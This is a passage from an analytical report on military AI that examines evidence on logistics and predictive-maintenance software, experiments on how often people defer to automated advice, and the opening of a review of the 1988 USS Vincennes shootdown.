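The directives pay little attention to logistics, although the case for military AI is least disputed there. Few people object to software that keeps a fuel truck off a mined road or gets a failing gearbox replaced before take-off, but people disagree about how often it has done either. The US Army has published estimates of the danger on its supply routes, but there is much less evidence of how far AI has reduced it.

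### The danger on the road

*Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a report for the Army Environmental Policy Institute, estimated casualties per fuel or water convoy in Iraq and Afghanistan. The estimate includes soldiers and civilians who were killed or wounded.

The Army recorded 263 resupply casualties in Iraq and 75 in Afghanistan in fiscal year 2007. Fuel made up about half of what convoys carried by volume, and water a fifth, so the researchers assigned casualties in the same proportions. The Army did not report how many convoys it ran, so they estimated the number by dividing the fuel delivered by 97,818 gallons, the capacity of a typical convoy of 16 supply trucks.

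In Iraq, 502 million gallons of fuel worked out to 5,133 convoys. These had 132 casualties, a rate of 0.026 per convoy, or one for every 38.5 convoys. Afghanistan was more dangerous, with 38 casualties in an estimated 897 fuel convoys, or one for every 24. Water convoys had about one casualty for every 62 convoys in Iraq and one for every 29 in Afghanistan.

These rates are rough, partly because they assume that every truck was full. If the trucks were half empty, there were twice as many convoys, and each was half as dangerous. The danger also changed quickly. Resupply casualties in Iraq fell from 994 in 2004 to 263 in 2007, while those in Afghanistan rose from 11 to 75. In April 2013 an assistant secretary of the Army said one in 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty, according to *Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013). Her figure is not directly comparable with these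 rates, because a convoy with five casualties would count only once.

Eady and colleagues also projected that 20 brigades in Iraq would suffer 35 fewer casualties over five years if they used 10 per cent less fuel, which seems too high. Those brigades would use about 47 million gallons a year, or 9 per cent of the fuel delivered in Iraq in 2007, so their share of that year's 132 casualties would be about 12. Reducing that by a tenth would prevent about 6 casualties over five years. The projection is larger because the study applied the casualty rate for a whole delivery to each of the four legs of the supply route.

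The study examined pipelines and solar panels rather than AI. Planning software would mostly help by sending fuller trucks and avoiding unnecessary runs. The study's method cannot show how many casualties that would prevent, because it assumes that every convoy is already full.

### Fewer soldiers in each convoy

Automated driving could also reduce the number of soldiers in supply convoys. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) compared three designs with current practice. Keeping one soldier in each following truck to monitor the software would put 28 per cent fewer soldiers at risk. A crewed lead truck followed by uncrewed ones would put 37 per cent fewer at risk, and a convoy with no crewed vehicles 78 per cent fewer. RAND's estimates are among the clearest of how automation might protect supply troops, although this software drives the truck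 and is not decision support.

The percentages refer to soldiers exposed to danger rather than casualties. If a truck with no one aboard stops at an obstacle its software cannot handle, the whole convoy becomes an easier target. Developers had tested the technology mainly on roads with standard markings and signs, but an Army convoy may have to cross open terrain and encounter herds of animals. RAND therefore recommended starting with a soldier in every truck.

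Georgetown Security Studies Review cites another RAND figure for that design, a 38 per cent rise in soldier productivity. This appears to be the same saving expressed differently. If a job that took 100 soldiers now takes 72, the original 100 can run about 39 per cent more convoys. They would deliver more supplies, but the same number of soldiers would be on the road.

In 2020, RAND considered the automated convoy design with a soldier in every truck ready for use. Four years later, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, was still paying companies to build prototype self-driving kits for Army supply trucks. There is no public casualty record from automated convoys in combat.

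### From a sensor reading to a work order

In April 2018 a hydraulic pump failed on a US Air Force KC-135 tanker landing at Rota in Spain. The base had no spare, so the aircraft sat for five days. According to Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness*, the same kind of failure happened two dozen times in four years and cost an estimated $6.6 million in downtime, or about $275,000 each time.

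To prevent a pump failure, a model would use sensor and repair records to estimate the probability that the pump will fail within a certain period, such as the next deployment. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software alerts a maintenance planner, who issues a work order. The mechanic should then add their findings to the records to improve the model.

The threshold depends on costs. Suppose a planned replacement costs $25,000 and a failure away from home costs $275,000. Replacing the pump is cheaper on average if the chance of failure is above 25,000/275,000, or about 9 per cent. (This leaves out the value of the life remaining in the old pump.)

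Suppose also that a squadron has 100 pumps, 10 of which would fail on the next deployment. The table shows what might happen at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Pumps replaced | Replaced unnecessarily | Failures in use | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No forecasts | 0 | 0 | 10 | $2.75 million |
| High | 5 | 1 | 6 | $1.78 million |
| Medium | 20 | 12 | 2 | $1.05 million |
| Low | 40 | 31 | 1 | $1.28 million |
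| Replace every pump | 100 | 90 | 0 | $2.50 million |

The medium threshold is cheapest, even though 12 of the 20 pumps removed would have lasted. A mechanic who keeps removing sound pumps may reasonably think the software is broken, unless someone explains the costs. The best threshold also varies by place. At a home base with spares on the shelf, a failure might cost only $50,000, and replacing a pump would be worthwhile only if its chance of failure were above 50 per cent. If a failure could kill the crew, the threshold should be much lower.

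The table assumes that the squadron has 20 spare pumps, which is often unrealistic. Air Force Times reports that during early tests on the C-5 transport, supply problems led the Air Force to rely on sensor alerts for only about 20 per cent of its predictive maintenance and on failure-history forecasts for the rest. When spares are scarce, replacing a pump that might fail can use up a part that a grounded aircraft needs.

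It is also hard to learn how often the alerts are right. A pump that has been removed can no longer fail in flight, so someone has to inspect it and record what they find. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the services had no standard way to mark parts removed because of a forecast. Without one, they cannot reliably count false alerts.

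### What the auditors found

The inspector general set out to check whether predictive maintenance was meeting its cost and availability goals. The auditors had to change the question because no weapon system had fully adopted it. GAO reached a similar conclusion in December 2022, 20 years after the Pentagon first told the services to start.

Officials did give GAO some examples of benefits. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. The head of the Army's aviation and missile command said the discovery may have saved two lives. The Army also credited predictive maintenance with helping to avoid four serious accidents.

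F/A-18 crews can become impaired in flight by a lack of oxygen or a change in cabin pressure. These episodes rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017, including those in a related aircraft. The Navy reported that the number fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced a tool for assessing the jets' condition in 2019. This is unusually direct evidence that predictive maintenance makes crews safer, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. GAO also notes that predictive maintenance doesn't always use AI.

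The services' other figures vary in what they measure:

| Equipment | Result reported to GAO | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Army Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million and 5,324 maintenance hours over six years | Estimated cost avoided, hours moved to other work |
| Army Chinook helicopters | $24 million and 6,237 maintenance hours | Estimated cost avoided, hours moved to other work |
| Marine amphibious vehicles | 32% less downtime and 6% more availability after 18 months | Change during a trial |
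| Navy and Marine H-1 helicopters | 29 emergency landings avoided | Estimate of events that did not happen |
| Eight Air Force C-5 transports | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance in under two years | Estimated cost avoided, hours eliminated |

The savings in money are not proportional to the savings in time. The Black Hawk programme moved fewer hours than the Chinook programme but reported nine times the savings in money. The C-5 figures come to more than $14,000 for each hour of maintenance. The totals must include much more than mechanics' time, and they depend on which other costs officials chose to count. Army officials told GAO that they lacked the historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

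By January 2026, three years after the audit, the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, according to GAO's tracking page. Six of the seven still open concern ways to measure or monitor results, and most of the services had not shown how they would know whether predictive maintenance worked. The Navy now has a dashboard and annual reporting. The Army expects its first established predictive-maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027, and the Air Force had not yet reported that its metrics were finished.

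Readiness figures for whole fleets show no obvious gain. The Air Force began using predictive maintenance on some KC-135 parts in 2019 and expanded it in 2021. But GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) found that the KC-135 and the newer KC-46A missed their availability standards every year from 2019 to 2025. The share of tankers able to perform all their missions also fell. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) reports that delays at Air Force repair depots have grown considerably since 2019.

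The tankers might have done even worse without the forecasts, so these results do not show that the forecasts failed. Maintenance units need parts and qualified staff to act on a forecast. Mechanics told GAO that the main problem was a lack of parts, and officials at one base said that about 75 per cent of their maintainers lacked the necessary experience.

Boeing based the KC-46A tanker on a civilian aircraft, and planners carried over civilian assumptions about how long its parts would last. Military crews used the aircraft much harder, so parts failed far earlier than expected and the Air Force had too few replacements. A model trained on airline data could overestimate the life of military parts in the same way.

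### PANDA's record

The Air Force made PANDA its official tool for predictive maintenance in 2023. Its best-known result comes from certain systems on the B-1 bomber. An officer in the programme said PANDA had led to "a complete elimination of unscheduled breaks" and 51 per cent fewer hours of unscheduled maintenance on those systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (2023). If those systems had accounted for a tenth of the bomber's hours of unscheduled maintenance, the reduction for the whole aircraft would be about 5 per cent.

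The supplier, C3 AI (2025), made a larger claim, that PANDA had the potential to increase aircraft availability "by up to 25%" across the Air Force. This is a projection, and it is unclear whether the figure is a relative increase or percentage points. If 60 of 100 aircraft are available, the first would mean up to 15 more aircraft and the second up to 25.

The U.S. Air Force's public descriptions give less information about outcomes. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says its predictive-maintenance office saves thousands of maintenance hours a year, and the Air Force counts alerts. Neither gives a rate of false alerts or a comparison with similar aircraft that did not use PANDA. General Arnold Bunch, then head of Air Force Materiel Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had to find a way to measure the "true value" of its predictive-maintenance programmes.

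In August 2026 DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force planned to add AI maintenance tools to the B-52 bomber within a year. The aircraft has decades of records, but Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who manages the bomber programmes, said turning them into reliable forecasts was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Another officer was asking suppliers where their data came from and how they would deal with poor records.

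One of the few direct tests of AI against an existing method involved spare parts for the A-10C attack aircraft. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024) compared several models trained on past data with the Air Force's software for predicting which parts a unit should take on deployment. The existing software predicted poorly for many parts. The AI model was more accurate and much more cost-effective.

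However, when Zhang and colleagues updated the existing method with the same kind of data, it performed nearly as well as the AI model. Much of the gain therefore came from better data, which does not necessarily require AI. Extracting the data by hand was slow, so the AI model was practical only as a demonstration. The researchers also doubted that peacetime records would be adequate for a war, when failures that are now rare might become common.

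### When the software grounded sound aircraft

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) was supposed to manage the F-35 fighter's maintenance, spare parts and mission planning, but it relies on an electronic record of each major part's history. If a record is missing or wrong, ALIS may report that the aircraft should not fly, even if the part is sound.

GAO visited five F-35 locations for its 2020 report *Weapon System Sustainment*, and users at all five said that the software showed aircraft as grounded even when mechanics knew they had fitted the right part. Mechanics spent hours correcting records or keeping their own outside the system. One Air Force unit estimated that this extra work took more than 45,000 hours a year. Some squadron leaders accepted the risk and flew the aircraft anyway.

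Those leaders had evidence that was missing from ALIS, because mechanics had seen and installed the parts. Like mechanics who distrust forecasts built on bad records, they were mostly not showing algorithm aversion. If they had deferred to ALIS, sound aircraft would have stayed on the ground.

But overriding the system can become a habit. Suppose ALIS grounds 100 aircraft, 95 because of bad records and 5 because of real faults. A commander who always obeys keeps 95 usable aircraft on the ground, and one who always overrides sends 5 unsafe ones into the air. Checking each case is the sensible policy, but at two hours each, the checks would take 200 hours and use up some of the time the software was meant to save. Correcting the records would help more than telling commanders to trust the system.

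The Navy saw this on a smaller scale aboard the destroyer USS Mason. During the first trial of predictive maintenance on a ship, the crew did not act on the software's alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the alerts, officials told GAO. The Navy made both changes together, so it is unclear from the trial which mattered more.

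In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS with a cloud-based system called ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network. It planned to finish by December 2022 but missed that date. GAO had warned that the department had no process for measuring ALIS's performance and did not know how the system's faults affected readiness across the fleet. The department also needs to measure the performance and effects of a new system, because faulty records can carry over from the old one.

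### From weeks to hours, and then to seconds

Planning software has a longer record. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, helped US planners schedule transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. Planners entered what had to move, where it was and when it had to arrive, and the software found conflicts, such as two units needing the same ship. DART produced a plan in hours, where older methods would have taken weeks.

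DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI, but DARPA had funded DART and was assessing its own success. The saving in planning time is still plausible, because the software automated a large scheduling problem whose constraints people could state precisely. A planner could check whether a ship was double-booked without trusting the program's judgement.

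In 2025 the US Air Force tested software for battle planning in a series of experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Military teams and software proposed courses of action for the same simulated battle problems. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

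Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said in September 2025 that the software had produced more plans more quickly, but that not all of them were completely viable, which meant people still had to check them.

The third experiment had better results. According to the Air Force, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those written by people. People took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90 per cent faster. The problems were simulated, and the comparison is between the best software and all the human teams together. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that plans written by people are safer.

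The time saved in practice will depend on how many plans someone has to read. If a staff would have written three and the software writes 90, reading each for one minute takes an hour and a half, longer than the 19 minutes people needed to write their own. The software can shorten the list by ranking the plans, but the commander then depends on its ranking. A small set of clearly different plans would probably save more time than a large one.

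### Whether AI has saved lives

No published study appears to have measured how many deaths or injuries military logistics AI has prevented. The convoy study estimated casualties without considering AI, and RAND estimated how many soldiers automation would keep off the road. The Apache gearbox is the best individual case, but nobody can know whether the crew would otherwise have died. Sensors detected the gearbox fault, and that may not have required AI.

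Part of the difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet has one a year, and good forecasts would halve that number. Researchers would have to compare two such fleets, one with the forecasting software and one without, for about 47 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If each fleet would also have 50 emergency landings a year without the software, and forecasts halved that number, one year would be enough to detect the difference in landings.

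The services could therefore learn a good deal from less serious, more common events. An air force could first give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its squadrons and count emergency landings, aborted flights and false alerts in both groups. For supply planning, it could count convoys, how full they were and how many people travelled in them. This would test whether the software reduced the danger that commanders have a duty not to impose unnecessarily, though it would not directly measure lives saved.

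## How often people defer: the experiments

Deference is easier to measure than lives saved, because an experimenter can give people deliberately wrong advice and count how many follow it. Psychologists have done this since the 1990s, mostly with students, doctors and online volunteers. Published rates of deference range from about 4 to 67 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and in how well participants could do the task without help.

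### A simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to stay on target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map were always right.

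The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), while students without it missed only 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges and map contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. A later experiment with 144 students produced slightly lower averages, 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors.

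On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent for each kind of error. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Some may have deferred to save effort while the joystick took up their attention, rather than because they believed the aid was right.

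The aid still improved their scores. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid got about 83 right, and those without it got 72. That gain of 11 outweighed about six extra errors on the other events, so students with the aid scored 88.7 out of 100 overall, compared with 83.7 for those without it. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about one event in five. But this count treats every event as equally important.

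### Why a better aid can mean less checking

An aid that rarely fails gives people little reason to check it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that people made significantly more errors of deference with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 labels and found them all right will feel that checking the next one is a waste of time, and may have stopped checking by the time the aid makes a mistake.

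AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, likewise warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), another review, found that both experts and novices monitored automated systems poorly, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome the problem.

People who defer more often to an aid can still make fewer errors if the aid is more accurate. Suppose an aid is wrong 100 times in 1,000 and its users follow 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations, making 40 errors. If a better aid is wrong only 10 times in 1,000 and its users follow 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, they make 8 errors.

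Greater deference can more easily cancel out a small improvement in accuracy. If the better aid were wrong 90 times and its users followed half of those recommendations, they would make 45 errors, five more than before. Something similar may have happened in a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters who had higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

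For armed forces, a sudden fall in accuracy is probably the greater danger. Analysts might get used to a model that is right 99 times in 100. If the enemy then changed its camouflage and the model became less accurate, the analysts would still trust it as much as before and would follow many more wrong labels.

The evidence on workload is less consistent. The 2010 review linked poor monitoring to situations where several tasks compete for attention. Lyell and Coiera also found deference in single tasks, typically diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. They suggest mental load matters more than the number of tasks. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often people deferred wrongly. Lyell and Coiera also caution that few studies tested whether these errors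 were significantly more common than in a group without the aid. Critics of fast targeting have good reason to expect haste to increase deference, but these experiments do not establish by how much.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical experiments are useful because they involve trained professionals judging ambiguous images, much as image analysts do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

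Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. The three groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so the experts' main advantage was in resisting bad advice, though they still misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to wrong advice, not how often a hospital's software would mislead them.

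The overall result is very different when the advice is usually right. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, preventing about nine mistakes per 100 scans. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two per 100 scans, to automation bias.

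There is less evidence about language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues' online volunteers also corrected fewer of a language model's mistakes when they could see its suggested answers. Fluent, confident sentences might make wrong advice more persuasive than a label or a score, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

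### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment with a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. Participants learned to recognise features such as the shape of the wing tips, and practised on five aircraft. They then had either ten or seven seconds in each of ten rounds to classify a partly hidden aircraft.

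In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions attributed it to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being in training. In fact, the experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation would be right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of the technology. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

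Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, though, because some people switch to correct a mistake. Someone who never switches makes no commission errors but also ignores all good advice. A separate comparison among people who had done badly in practice is more informative. Those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

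People also deferred to other people. They switched most often when the advice came from a fully trained human analyst, and less often when it came from a fully tested algorithm. When both were still in training, they preferred the algorithm's advice. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

Participants often had good reason to follow the recommendation. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone guessing loses little by following a recommendation from a supposedly well-tested source. The results apply more to beginners than to trained analysts.

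### The West Point comparison

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while the civilians identified 52 per cent.

The researchers' main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation.

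| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of those rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Predicted chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The predictions in the last row estimate how often people follow a recommendation when it is wrong. They come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. They are roughly double the smaller percentages, as expected if about half the advice was wrong.

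The figures for rejecting right advice probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answers. They write that they looked at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests they also included advice that agreed with it. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 they report. If they counted all of those rounds, a civilian who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would be recorded as rejecting right advice.

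The researchers acknowledge that people who kept their answers may have been confident in them rather than distrustful of the algorithm. Their finding that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore weak evidence that soldiers will ignore good software.

The same way of counting would understate deference to wrong advice, because people who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm had no reason to switch. If participants' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 35 per cent of the civilians who had a right answer and received wrong advice gave up their answer, compared with about 11 per cent of the cadets. These estimates are rough, since people probably did worse when timed, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage may be larger than the published figures imply.

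Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as fully tested as for those described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Calibrated reliance requires responding to such descriptions when they are accurate. In this experiment they weren't, because both kinds of adviser were right at random. An officer who trusts software because a supplier calls it well tested depends on the supplier's honesty and the quality of the tests.

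Kahn and her colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results. That is plausible, but in their model neither knowledge of AI nor performance in practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may have differed from the civilians in other ways, such as motivation. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The civilians also took part three years before the cadets, when few people had much experience of language models.

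The participants were students rather than serving officers. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because participants always received advice before they could correct an answer.

Studies of attitudes also suggest that military personnel are cautious. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 survey experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko, and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that software understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But what people say about trust may not match what they do. Skitka's students thought their aid was less accurate than it was, and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

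### Random advice about killing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission to test whether people defer less when a mistake could kill a child. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile.

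The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It then agreed or disagreed with their identifications at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3 per cent of the time in an online version with 423 people. Disagreement reduced accuracy from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

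The robot's human appearance explains little of this. In the version closest to a label on an analyst's screen, one online group saw a machine that showed its assessments in a text box and did not react to their answers. They still reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when it disagreed.

Participants were unsure of their first answers, rating their confidence at about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident than those who changed them. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the stakes seem to have influenced them somewhat.

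Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military identification. Participants could not look at the symbol again, ask for another image or find out whether the robot had been right before. Changing an uncertain answer was understandable if they thought the robot had a better memory. The experiment is most relevant to human review that exists in name only.

### When people should have deferred more

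All these experiments give people bad advice on purpose, so they reveal little about the good advice that people ignore. A better test compares how the person, the machine and the two together perform on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments of this kind, and is the review that *READY or Not* cites.

People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results usually vary) higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. That gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks that required a choice between fixed options. Approving or rejecting a target is a choice of that kind.

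When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments in the review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with help from an AI, which was right 73 per cent of the time by itself. They would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers, so on balance they deferred too little. In a test of identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Human checking is therefore most likely to improve accuracy when people are at least as good as the software, but armed forces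 buy software partly because they expect it to be better than people.

A newer analysis finds much the same pattern with generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments varied widely, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular headquarters. Paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so results from online participants should be applied to trained staff with caution.

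### Why the rates differ

The rates are hard to compare because the experimenters counted different things.

| Study | Participants | How often the aid was right | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | 88 of 100 events | Missed 41% of unannounced events, followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Young civilians | At random | Followed 18% of wrong advice |
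| *What is Human in Judgment?* | West Point cadets | At random | Followed 8% of wrong advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Laboratory and online participants | At random | Changed 58% and 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |

The figures from Holbrook and colleagues include cases in which the robot was right but leave out cases in which it agreed with the participant. The West Point figures appear to leave out cases in which the advice was right and include those in which it agreed with the participant. The gap between 67 per cent and 8 per cent would be smaller if both studies had counted only people who began with a right answer and then received wrong advice.

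The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. Cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memories. But ease of checking does not fully explain how often people deferred, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Unlike the cadets, the students had not given an answer before the aid gave its own, and they also had to operate a joystick.

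In most of the studies, people were more likely to resist bad advice if they were good at the task or confident in their answers. This was true of experienced radiologists, people who did well in aircraft practice and participants who clearly remembered the symbol. It fits the finding that people add most to AI when they outperform it. In the West Point model, however, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The overall pattern still gives some support to Vallor's argument that people need to practise making decisions to be able to overrule automated advice.

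### The experiment still to be done

None of these experiments tested serving officers using a fielded system under time pressure, with errors as rare as they would be in a good system. An aid that is wrong half the time lets researchers learn a lot from ten rounds per person, but users might eventually notice that it is useless. Users of a very accurate system would have good reason to stop checking it, so laboratory rates could understate how often officers would accept a rare mistake. The rates could also overstate this, because officers have training, colleagues and legal responsibility for the result.

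The experiment takes longer when errors are rare. To estimate a rate of deference to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need to observe responses to about 96 wrong recommendations. Officers would have to review 9,600 recommendations if one in 100 were wrong, and 96,000 if one in 1,000 were wrong. At the Army's implied pace of 72 seconds each, reviewing 96,000 would take 1,920 hours.

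A cell of 20 people could do it in 12 eight-hour days. Researchers would need more time to allow for differences between officers and to test a comparison group without the software. To count omission errors, they would have to plant missed targets as well as false labels. The Army could collect much of this data during the large exercises it already runs with Maven.

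## What happened when forces relied on these systems

When errors happen in war rather than in a planned experiment, investigators have to work out afterwards what people saw, what they believed and whether they could have known better. Five cases between 1988 and 2026 bear on how far armed forces defer to their software. In the earliest, the crew's mistake was closer to disregarding the software than deferring to it.

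### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks and other data so that a crew can identify and attack aircraft.

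Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's recollections with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use. Several crew members remembered it descending and speeding up as it approached. One had also reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings showed no such code from that aircraft. Captain Will Rogers fired after repeated radio warnings went unanswered.

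The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expected an attack unconsciously made the data fit one. On this account, the crew did not make a commission error, because Aegis had given them no wrong recommendation to follow. They also seem to have misread the display rather than distrusted it, so there is little sign of algorithm aversion.

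Accounts differ over how clear the correct data were. Military aircraft can send the same type of code as airliners, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. The ship's large screens showed the aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. To see that it was climbing, someone had to compare successive figures on a smaller screen during a gun battle.

The inquiry also suggested that the F-14 code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator's identification equipment may still have been pointing there. If so, the crew did accept one misleading reading from a machine. Later analysts have suggested that track numbers also caused confusion. The airliner briefly had two, and the network then gave the discarded number to a different aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number could have heard the wrong plane's altitude.

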